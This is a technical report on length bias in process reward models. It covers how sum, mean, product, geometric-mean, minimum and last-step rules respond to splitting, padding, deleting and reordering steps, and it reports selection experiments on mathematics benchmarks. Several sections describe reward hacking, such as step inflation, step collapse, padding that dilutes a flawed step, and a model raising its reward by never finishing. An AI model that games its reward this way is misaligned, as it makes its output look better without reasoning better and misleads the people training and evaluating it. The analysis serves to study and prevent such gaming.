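# Length bias and step inflation when chains of reasoning are scored step by step

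## Scoring a chain of reasoning step by step

Large language models do better on hard problems when they write out their working before the answer. Researchers often split this working into steps, score each step with a second model, and combine the scores into a single number. They use that number to pick the best of several answers or to train the model further. The number has a length bias if it depends on the length of the working in a way that does not reflect the quality of the reasoning. If more steps bring more reward during training, the model can learn to write more steps without reasoning any better. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and open models of modest size, and it may not carry over to other subjects or to the largest systems.

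### Chains, steps and scores

A model's written working is called a *chain of thought*. The technique spread in 2022, when researchers found that models wrote out intermediate steps and got better results if the prompt included a few worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Newer models write much longer chains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes chains of hundreds to thousands of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

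A *step* is one unit of the chain, and where it ends depends on convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained OpenAI's model for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to put each step on its own line, so that a program could split the text at the line breaks. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning research, puts a special marker after each step. Sullivan and Koller note in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2026) that other methods split the text where the model was least certain what to write next. The same text can have four steps under one convention and nine under another.

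A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step in a chain of reasoning. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from a chain of $k$ steps, $S = (s_1, \ldots, s_k)$, to a list of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1. For example, a problem might ask how much change Mia gets from a 20-dollar note if she buys four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook for 5 dollars. A PRM might score a solution as follows (the scores are invented).

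| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 0.98 |
| 2 | With the notebook the total is 12 + 5 = 17 dollars. | 0.96 |
| 3 | The change is 20 − 17 = 3 dollars. | 0.97 |

Had the second line read "12 + 5 = 18", a good PRM would have given it a score near zero.

The PRM is usually a language model. At the end of each step it predicts a label, such as "+" or "−", and the probability of the positive label is the step's score. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before giving a verdict. Both kinds read the problem and all the earlier steps along with the current one, so if someone edits line 1 and runs the PRM again (*rescoring*), the score of line 3 can change even though its text has not.

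### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from chains with labelled steps, and the labels determine what a high score means. The important case for length is the filler line, a true statement that doesn't advance the solution, such as "The note is worth 20 dollars." Labelling schemes differ on whether this is a good step.

Human annotation is the oldest source of step labels. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and moved closer to the solution, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The team got its best results by treating neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, so a filler line counted as a good step. In the first phase of the project, labellers built solutions one step at a time, and many chains got stuck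 in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

Sampled continuations can provide step labels without anyone having to judge individual steps. A model continues the chain several times from the end of a step, and the share of continuations that reach a correct result estimates the chance of success from that point. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to writing software tests, uses eight continuations per step. It compares the share after the step with the share before it, and labels the step positive if the relative score reaches a threshold. Sampling noise aside, a filler line that leaves the chance of success unchanged is labeled positive at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 1.1, which requires a step to raise that chance. Human checkers agreed with 404 of 450 labels.

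Labels of this kind estimate the chance of a right final answer, not whether the step itself is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), calls these "value" labels and separates them from labels for correctness. A step can be logically correct without improving the odds of a right final answer.

The remaining source of step labels is another model's judgment. Zeng and colleagues had a larger language model look for the earliest bad step in each chain. They labelled the steps before it as correct and discarded the steps after it. Their instructions counted irrelevant steps as bad, so the model should mark filler as bad. When the team checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model on 83% of the chains it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. Agreement on the passed chains fell to 7% when the team removed the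 definitions and the reference answer from the prompt.

Usefulness seems to be especially hard to label, yet a PRM must judge it to mark down padding. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies systems that search for documents before they answer, reports 84% agreement between a labelling model and human annotators. A second audit compared the labels with the judgements of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.82 for final answers but 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether the text added new and useful information. The figure for reasoning steps is rough because they made up only a tenth of that audit.

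### How an outcome reward differs

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. It is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a correct solution gets the same reward whether it takes three lines or thirty. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can often supply this reward, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that it is hard to game as long as the checker is sound. A process reward model (PRM), by contrast, is a learned model, and another model can exploit its errors.

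An outcome reward carries little information. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) found that 88% of incorrect solutions contained at least one correct step before the first error, and that on average the first error came about a third of the way through. An outcome reward gives no credit for those correct steps. It also gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

Step scores fill this gap, but something has to turn them into one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the subject, writes the process reward as a plain sum:

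$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. If no step can score below zero, adding a step can never lower the total.

### Two uses of the scores

*Best-of-N* selection improves answers without changing the model. The model writes N answers to the same problem, the PRM scores the steps of each, and the program keeps the answer with the highest combined score. An *aggregation rule* combines the step scores by taking their sum, mean, product, geometric mean or minimum, or by using only the score of the last step. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the minimum to choose among eight answers.

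In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, and their scores serve as rewards for an update that makes better-rewarded text more likely. The sum of the rewards along a chain is its *return*. With an outcome reward, the only reward comes at the end. With step rewards, a token's return is commonly the sum of the rewards from its own step to the end of the chain, so early tokens also get credit for later steps.

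A return of five points is good if the model normally gets three but poor if it normally gets eight, so training subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the normal return. The difference is the *advantage*. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Older methods train a separate model to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many of the training runs in later sections, compares answers with each other instead. It samples a group of answers to one problem and computes the advantage of answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

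$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the size of the group and "std" is the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the standard version, every token gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to. Step rewards do not fit this scheme directly, and the few projects that have combined them with GRPO had to modify the algorithm.

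### Where length enters

"Length" can mean the number of steps or the number of tokens, and one can change with little or no change in the other. A line break in the middle of a sentence adds a step but almost no tokens, while extra words within a sentence add tokens without adding a step. Either kind of length can affect the result at three places.

A process reward model (PRM) may score a single step higher because it is long, or because it belongs to a long chain, even though its content is no better. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest that PRMs are more prone to this bias than outcome rewards are, and that they favor wordier steps. Their measurement is weak support for that. They found that token length in PRM800K has a standard deviation of 71.7 across steps and 50.6 across whole solutions, but these figures don't show whether extra length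 raises the score.

The aggregation rule is another source of length bias. Suppose the PRM is fair and gives 0.95 to every step of two correct solutions, one with three steps and one with six. The sum ranks the six-step solution higher, the product ranks the three-step solution higher, and the mean ranks them equally. Length here means the number of steps, and the bias comes from the rule alone.

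Length also affects training through the way the reward is spread over tokens. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens with the same advantage. Tokens in short right answers likewise get more weight than tokens in long ones. A common variant divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. None of this requires a PRM, so a training run can show a length effect even when its step scores are sound.

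### Step inflation, step collapse and rearrangement

*Step inflation* is a model's learned tendency to produce more steps, by splitting or padding, because that raises its reward. After such training, the second line of Mia's problem might become three: "Now we need the total." "The total is the pens plus the notebook." "12 + 5 = 17 dollars." *Step collapse* is the opposite tendency, to put the whole solution into one or very few steps because that raises the reward: "4 × 3 + 5 = 17 and 20 − 17 = 3, so the change is 3 dollars." Liu and colleagues report both in models trained on mathematics. Some models inserted many correct but unnecessary steps and others wrote extremely few, with no gain in accuracy.

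Researchers can also change the structure of a finished chain and see how its score changes. Any such change is a *rearrangement*, and there are five kinds.

| Rearrangement | Example, from the solution above |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Step 2 becomes two lines: "Now add the notebook." and "The total is 12 + 5 = 17 dollars." |
| Merging | Steps 1 and 2 become one line: "Four pens cost 12 dollars, and with the notebook the total is 17 dollars." |
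| Adding | A new line follows step 2: "The note is worth 20 dollars." |
| Deleting | Step 1 disappears, and the chain opens with "With the notebook the total is 12 + 5 = 17 dollars." |
| Reordering | "The change is 20 − 17 = 3 dollars" moves ahead of the line that works out the 17. |

Splitting or merging steps can leave the reasoning unchanged, so a fair score should hardly change. A lower score may be right when steps are deleted or reordered, because that can damage the argument.

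### How widely PRMs are used in training

PRMs are better established for selecting answers than for training. *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labeling does not scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its reward without doing the task better, and retraining the PRM takes extra computation. DeepSeek instead used rule-based rewards to train its model's reasoning. It acknowledged that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

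Later accounts are similar. Liu and colleagues catalogue dozens of methods that train with step-level rewards, yet conclude that the need for PRMs in reinforcement learning "remains under debate". Sullivan and Koller say that learned PRMs have seen limited use in training, which they attribute to the cost of labels and to reward hacking. They could name only four earlier projects that used GRPO with step-level rewards. Their proof gives another reason to do without a PRM. Under mild assumptions, when several answers in a group begin with the same words, GRPO with an outcome reward already acts as if it were rewarding those shared openings as steps.

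Some 2026 work keeps the PRM but limits its role. *Save the Good Prefix* uses it only to find the first error in an answer already known to be wrong. *VeriGate* seeks to add step scores without losing the reliability of the answer checker. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the reward hacking to a mismatch between how PRM scores are used in selection and in training, and proposes training on the minimum step score instead of the sum.

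## What the arithmetic of each scoring rule implies

The sum and the minimum of the same step scores reward different changes to a chain, and much of that difference follows from arithmetic. A rule's formula is enough to work out whether the score rises when a model pads its chain, splits a step or leaves one out. These calculations assume that the unedited steps keep their scores, but rescoring the edited chain may strengthen, cancel or reverse the effects.

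### Six formulas

Let $p_1, \ldots, p_T$ be the scores of a chain's $T$ steps, each above 0 and no higher than 1.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ |
| Product | $\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$ |
| Minimum | $\min_t \, p_t$ |
| Last step | $p_T$ |

Researchers use all six rules in the table. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, while Zeng and colleagues used the minimum, the last step and the mean. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) applied the maximum, as well as every rule in the table except the geometric mean, to sets of eight answers.

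*Grounding the Score* (2026), a study of PRMs for problems with images, uses the geometric mean as its main rule and describes it as sensitive to any low-scoring step. That is true of short chains, but the effect of one low score shrinks as the chain gets longer. If one step scores 0.01 and all the others score 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.21 for a chain of three steps and 0.82 for a chain of thirty. The product is below 0.01 in both cases.

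The appropriate rule depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues' reading of the product holds exactly if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) builds a PRM on this principle. The PRM estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the chain goes wrong at step $t$ given that it has not gone wrong earlier, and the chance of reaching the right answer is the product of the terms $1 - h(t)$.

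Scores learned from sampled continuations estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues against multiplying these estimates, because they depend on one another, and against taking the lowest. The last estimate already accounts for the whole solution. If the estimated chance is 0.5 after each of four steps, multiplying gives 0.0625 instead of 0.5.

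### Adding a step

Suppose a model adds one step with score $q$. The sum rises by $q$, so with positive scores every added step pays. The product becomes $q$ times what it was, so it falls whenever $q$ is below 1. For a chain with mean $m$, the change in the mean is

$$\frac{Tm + q}{T+1} - m = \frac{q - m}{T+1}$$

Adding a step raises the arithmetic mean exactly when the new step scores above the current mean. The same is true of the geometric mean, except that the new step must score above the current geometric mean. The minimum never rises, and it falls only if the new step scores lower than every other step in the chain. The last-step score changes only if the new step comes at the end.

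For example, a solution with a doubtful second step might score (0.9, 0.5, 0.9). The model adds two lines that restate earlier results, and the PRM gives each 0.95.

| Rule | Original chain | With two restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Product | 0.405 | 0.366 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.9, or 0.95 if a restatement comes last |

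The doubtful step is as doubtful as before, but three of the rules now score the solution higher, and a fourth does if a restatement comes last. Whether this changes a best-of-N choice depends on the other candidates. Suppose the rival is a clean three-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step. Under the sum, one restatement puts the flawed solution ahead, by 3.25 to 2.7. Under the mean, it takes eight restatements to tie, and under the geometric mean, eleven to get ahead. No number of restatements helps under the product or the minimum.

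Under the mean and the geometric mean, an added step raises a chain's score only if it scores above the chain's current average, so padding can more easily help a weak chain. A restatement scored at 0.8 would raise the mean of the flawed solution and lower that of the clean one. Dividing by length therefore stops a chain from gaining merely by being longer, but it lets a poor chain dilute its errors with padding.

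Multiplying step scores discourages padding, but it also penalizes correct solutions for being long. A correct twenty-step solution that scores 0.97 on every step has a product of 0.54. It ranks below a three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, which has a product of 0.57 despite its weak middle step. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that their rule has a slight bias against solutions with more steps. For sound steps, the bias arises because the PRM scores them below 1. A restatement that is certainly true should score 1 and leave the product unchanged, but if it scores 0.97, each added line lowers the product by another 3%.

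### What machine translation did about length

Researchers in machine translation met this problem years before anyone trained a PRM. A neural translation model writes a sentence word by word and assigns each word a probability. The natural score for a sentence $e$ of $m$ words is the product of those probabilities, which programs compute as a sum of logarithms:

$$s(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(e_i \mid e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1})$$

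The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each further word lowers the score. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) gives this as the reason an uncorrected search favours short translations.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how severe length bias can become. Their systems used beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations at a time and drops the rest. With a beam of 10, Russian–English translations averaged 90% of the correct length. With a beam of 1,000, they averaged 31%, and 37.3% of them were empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. A wider beam finds higher-scoring translations, and the highest-scoring one was often the empty one, which the narrow beam had missed. Best-of-N selection can have the same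 problem, since a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a chain favored by the scoring rule's bias.

The simplest correction divides the score by the number of words. Murray and Chiang trace it to work from 2013 on recognising chords in audio, while *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) credits an early neural translation system, RNNSearch. Wu and colleagues began with this correction and then found that dividing by a power of the length worked better. The power $\alpha$ lay between 0 and 1, and values of 0.6 to 0.7 were usually best. Their final formula divides by

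$$\frac{(5 + m)^{\alpha}}{(5 + 1)^{\alpha}}$$

Raising the length correction $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6 increased BLEU from 30.3 to 31.1 on an English–French development set. The best value of $\alpha$ depended on the other terms in the score. With a mild bonus for covering the whole source sentence, the system reached 31.4 without any length correction, and full correction ($\alpha = 1$) lowered BLEU to 30.3.

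An older correction adds a constant $\gamma$ for every word, making the score $s(e) + \gamma m$. Murray and Chiang tuned the constant and found that it did slightly better than division overall. With the beam of 1,000, it brought BLEU back up to 25.7, against 25.3 for division. They also thought it strange that dividing by length changes the model without any matching change in its training. A constant reward also fixes the probability above which padding raises the score. At their tuned value of 0.562, that threshold is about 0.57, however good or bad the rest of the sentence is. The best constant varied with the task and the beam size, so it needs tuning each time.

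*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* describes a version of the per-word reward that stops growing once the translation reaches its expected length, which is predicted from the length of the source sentence. The length of a reasoning problem doesn't predict the length of its solution in the same way, because a one-line problem can need a page of working.

The same formulas apply to PRM scores, with steps in place of words. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, a benchmark for aggregation rules, writes the product and the geometric mean as members of one family:

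$$L_\alpha = \frac{1}{T^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the logarithm of the product, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the logarithm of the geometric mean. If all the candidate chains have the same number of steps, every member of the family ranks them identically. Otherwise the choice of $\alpha$ decides how easily padding pays. Comparing $L_\alpha$ before and after the addition of a step with score $q$ to a chain whose product is $P$ shows that it rises exactly when

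$$q > P^{\,(1 + 1/T)^{\alpha} - 1}$$

For the chain (0.9, 0.5, 0.9), the probability an added step must exceed to raise the score is 1 at $\alpha = 0$, about 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.74 at $\alpha = 1$. An intermediate $\alpha$ therefore makes padding harder without ruling it out, and the restatements at 0.95 would still raise the score at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Length normalisation can help longer or shorter outputs, depending on whether the scores being summed are negative or positive. Translation scores are sums of negative numbers, so dividing by length helps longer outputs. A sum of positive step scores favours chains with more steps, so dividing by the number of steps helps shorter chains.

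### Deleting a step

Deletion is addition in reverse. When a model drops step $k$ and the other scores stay put, the product goes from $P$ to $P / p_k$, which is higher whenever $p_k$ is below 1. For the geometric mean $G$, write $a_k = \log p_k$ and let $\bar{a}$ be the average of all $T$ logarithms. The new average is $(T\bar{a} - a_k)/(T-1)$, so the change is

$$\log G' - \log G = \frac{\bar{a} - a_k}{T - 1}$$

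Deleting a step raises the geometric mean of the step scores only if the deleted score was below that mean. The same is true of the ordinary mean. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single worst one, and the sum always falls.

In Zheng's example, a chain with step scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9) loses its third step. The product rises 42.9%, from 0.4536 to 0.6480, and the geometric mean rises 5.4%, from 0.8207 to 0.8653. The minimum rises from 0.7 to 0.8. If the chain loses its first step instead, the product still rises, to 0.504, but the geometric mean falls to 0.796.

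None of these formulas accounts for what the deleted step did. In the problem about Mia's change, a model could drop the filler line about the value of the note or the line that works out the price of the pens. If each line scores 0.95, dropping either one raises the product by 5.3%, although only dropping the price calculation leaves a gap in the argument.

Only the PRM can notice the gap, by giving lower scores to the steps that depended on the missing one. With new scores $p'_t$ for the remaining steps, the full change in the log of the product is

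$$-\log p_k + \sum_{t \neq k} \left( \log p'_t - \log p_t \right)$$

The first term is the automatic gain and the second is the effect of rescoring. In Zheng's example, the product of the remaining scores must fall to 0.7 times its original value to cancel the gain, as it would if the last score alone fell from 0.9 to 0.63. Experiments are needed to show how much real PRMs change the remaining scores. A higher score changes the selected answer only if it exceeds the other candidates' scores.

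### Splitting and merging steps

The splitting example and proof below are original to this report. A chain of two steps has scores (0.81, 0.81). If a line break splits each step in half, and each half is correct with probability 0.9 given everything before it, the new scores are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

| Rule | Two steps at 0.81 | Four steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.62 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.9 |
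| Product | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Last step | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Splitting each step in two leaves only the product unchanged. The minimum, which padding could not change, rises because each half contains less that could be wrong. A model rewarded by the minimum could therefore gain by dividing its work into ever smaller steps, without adding filler.

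The result depends on how the PRM scores the halves. In this example, the two halves' scores multiply to the original step's score, as correct conditional probabilities would. A PRM might instead give each half the score of the whole, 0.81. The mean, geometric mean and minimum then stay at 0.81, but the product drops to 0.43. With such a PRM, the product rewards merging steps, because one long step at 0.81 scores higher than two short steps at 0.81 each, and in the limit this creates an incentive for step collapse.

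No rule that goes up when the product goes up can both ignore splitting, as the product does with consistent probabilities, and avoid rewarding deletion. Let $f$ be any rule that turns a list of scores into one number, and suppose that replacing a score $p$ with two scores $q$ and $r$ never changes $f$ as long as $qr = p$.

Merging undoes a split, so it cannot change $f$ either. Start with any list $(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T)$ and merge the first two steps to get $(p_1 p_2, p_3, \ldots, p_T)$. After $T - 1$ merges only one step is left, and its score is the product of them all:

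$$f(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T) = f(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)$$

The value of $f$ therefore depends only on the product. Deleting a step with a score below 1 raises the product, and so raises $f$ if $f$ increases with the product.

A designer who works only with the list of scores thus has to accept one weakness or the other. The geometric mean doesn't protect against splitting, but it rewards deleting a step only if that step scores below average. Avoiding both weaknesses requires information from outside the list. The PRM can rescore the shortened chain low enough to cancel the gain from a deletion. Alternatively, a program can divide the text into steps, say at fixed intervals, instead of using the model's line breaks. Fixed intervals remove the gain from splitting but not the gain from filler, since more text still yields more steps.

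### Changing the order

Sums, products and minimums do not depend on the order of their terms. Five of the six rules therefore give a shuffled chain the same score as the original if the step scores do not change. The last-step rule can give a different score only if a different step comes last.

An aggregation rule cannot detect that a step uses a result the chain has not yet reached, so any penalty has to come from rescoring. In Mia's problem, the PRM must detect that a line uses the 17 before the chain has derived it, and lower that line's score.

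Some rules do depend on order. *Grounding the Score* also tried a streak score, in which each correct step adds the length of the current run of correct steps and each incorrect step subtracts 1. For five steps with one error, the total before normalisation is 9 if the error comes last and 5 if it comes in the middle. The streak score still does not measure whether a step follows from the ones before it.

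### Rewards for progress

All six rules work on scores that are never negative. A reward in training can instead measure how much a step changed the solution's prospects. Let $V_t$ be the estimated chance of a right final answer after step $t$, and $V_0$ the chance before the first step. Step $t$ earns the difference $V_t - V_{t-1}$, which is negative if the step made things worse. The rewards of the whole chain add up to

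$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \cdots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

The intermediate values cancel, so the sum *telescopes* to the final value minus the initial one. If the chance of success starts at 0.4 and then moves to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, which total 0.5. A filler line after the second step leaves the chance at 0.5, so its reward is 0. If the rewards were the values themselves, the same line would raise the total from 2.0 to 2.5.

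Under progress rewards, the credit for step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, which equals $V_T - V_{t-1}$ however many steps lie in between. Since $V_0$ is the same for every answer to a problem, ranking answers by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by their last-step score. Progress rewards therefore remove the step count from the total but keep any error in the final estimate, so the ranking will still be biased toward long chains if the PRM overrates them at their last step.

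Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define step rewards this way for mathematics problems and add them to an outcome reward. They estimate the chance that a second model, the "prover", will solve the problem if it takes over from each point. If the prover is strong enough to solve the problem anyway, a line that merely restates the question doesn't change its chance of success. The line therefore earns no progress reward, but it would earn a high reward if steps were scored by the chance of success itself.

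The general result is older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave an agent's best policy, meaning its best way of choosing actions, unchanged. Their answer uses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number attached to each state the agent can be in. For written reasoning, the state is the problem plus the text so far. On moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives

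$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ moves, the discounted total telescopes as before:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$. If it cannot gain from the end term either, the extra rewards shift every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

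In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A model reasoning in writing could do something similar by making a dubious claim and then withdrawing it. If the chance of success goes from 0.6 to 0.4 and back, the two changes cancel when both are counted, but a rule that rewards gains and ignores losses would add 0.2 to the score each time the model did this.

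The protection against length bias depends on four conditions, the first of which is that losses count in full. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, proved that a bonus for gains alone gives a positive total reward on every loop along which the potential varies. They also tested such a bonus on an agent navigating small grids, and the agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs.

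Another condition is that the same discount factor appears in the step reward and in the total. If a trainer pays plain differences but discounts the total with $\gamma < 1$, the sum over an endless episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = -V_0 + (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} V_t$$

The second term rewards the agent for spending time in promising states. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, point out that this encourages stagnation. On three tasks with real robots, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% when they removed the potential-based form, and the robots tended to reach a good-enough position and stay there. The opposite mismatch, a discounted difference in an undiscounted total, subtracts $(1-\gamma)V_t$ at each step before the last and so favours shorter chains. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values near 0.9, a hundred extra steps lower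 the total by about 0.9. *Linking Process to Outcome* sets the discount factor to 1, which avoids both problems.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual convention of setting the potential to zero in every final state. If there is also an outcome reward $R$ and no discounting, the chain's rewards sum to $R - V_0$, and the step rewards cannot change which answer is best. Without the convention, a model can gain reward from an ending that the PRM overrates. Chains that hit a length limit also need a final potential. If an unfinished chain kept its last value of, say, 0.9, it would score higher than a finished chain with a wrong answer, so the model might gain by never finishing.

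Finally, the trainer must use the plain total. Dividing it by the number of steps creates a length bias here, even though it looks like a sensible fix for ordinary scores. A gain of 0.5 averages 0.17 per step over three steps but 0.10 over five, so a good chain scores higher if it is short. A bad chain scores higher if it is long, because a loss of 0.4 averages −0.13 per step over three steps and −0.08 over five.

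Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the best policy, not how a model learns. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, a potential based on straight-line distance met the conditions but did not detectably speed up learning compared with no extra reward. It also more than doubled the number of times the agent walked into lava early in training.

### The rules side by side

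The table assumes that all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 and that unedited steps keep their scores. Splitting a step replaces its score with two scores whose product equals the original, and merging two steps replaces their scores with the product. The bottom row uses chances of success instead, so splitting a step adds an intermediate value without changing the final one.

| Rule | Splitting | Merging | Adding | Deleting | Reordering |
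|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Mean | Usually rises | Usually falls | Rises if the new score is above the mean | Rises if the lost score was below the mean | No change |
| Product | No change | No change | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Geometric mean | Rises | Falls | Rises if the new score is above the geometric mean | Rises if the lost score was below the geometric mean | No change |
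| Minimum | Rises if the step was the only lowest one | Falls if the merged score is a new low | Falls if the new score is a new low | Rises if the step was the only lowest one | No change |
| Last step | Rises if the last step is split | Falls if the last step is merged | Changes only at the end | Changes only at the end | Changes only if a different step comes last |
| Sum of differences | No change | No change | Changes only at the end | Changes only at the end | Changes only if a different step comes last |

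## Selection experiments: the same answers ranked by different rules

To isolate the effect of an aggregation rule, researchers sample a set of answers once, score every step once, and use each rule to pick an answer from the same set. Two pairs of rules are especially useful for studying length. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of steps, so a gap in accuracy between them shows the effect of favouring chains with more steps. The product is the geometric mean raised to the power of the number of steps, so a gap between those two shows the effect of favouring chains with fewer steps.

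### Best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems

Cinquin and colleagues compared six rules on 23 datasets, ranging from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. They mainly wanted to know whether a PRM can guide a search through partial solutions, and used best-of-8 selection as the baseline. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem, and the matching 7-billion-parameter PRM scored them. Blank lines separated the steps, which averaged 9.7 per answer.

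The table gives accuracy averaged over the datasets, with standard errors. The p-values come from comparing each method with the last-step rule. The final column gives the correlation between a rule's score and the correctness of the answer, averaged with equal weight for each dataset.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | p-value against last step | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7 ± 5.1 | – | 0.48 |
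| Minimum | 72.2 ± 5.0 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 72.1 ± 5.0 | 0.444 | 0.48 |
| Product | 72.0 ± 5.0 | 0.408 | 0.46 |
| Majority vote | 71.4 ± 5.1 | 0.010 | – |
| Maximum | 68.8 ± 5.4 | below 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 67.6 ± 5.3 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |

Majority vote selects the most common final answer without using the PRM. A perfect selector would have reached 79.8%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight answers was right.

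The standard errors are wide mostly because the datasets differ in difficulty, so overlap between them doesn't mean the methods perform equally well. With the last-step rule, accuracy ranged from 13% on a 2025 competition set to 100% on a set of SAT questions. The p-values are more informative because they come from a test on the differences between methods within each dataset. In that test, the sum and the maximum differed significantly from the last step, but the minimum, the mean and the product did not.

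The sum did worse than the mean on all 23 datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The two rules differ only in that the mean divides by the number of steps, so the loss comes from favouring chains with more steps. It was large enough to make the sum less accurate than a vote that ignored the PRM's scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems where nearly every answer was right, the sum was only 0.3 points worse. On multiple-choice questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the sum scored 56.1% and the mean 77.8%.

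The correlations show the same pattern. The minimum had the highest correlation with correctness on 14 datasets, while the sum's correlation was negative on six. The study reports overall correlations of 0.575 for the minimum and 0.024 for the sum, which are not plain averages of the datasets. A higher correlation does not guarantee better selection, because a rule can raise its correlation by scoring answers to easy problems high and answers to hard ones low, while selection only compares answers to the same problem. On the SAT set, the last step had a correlation of 0.69 and the product 0.33, yet both rules picked a right answer every time.

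The maximum also favours chains with more steps, since adding a step can never lower it. In addition, one good step can hide any number of bad ones.

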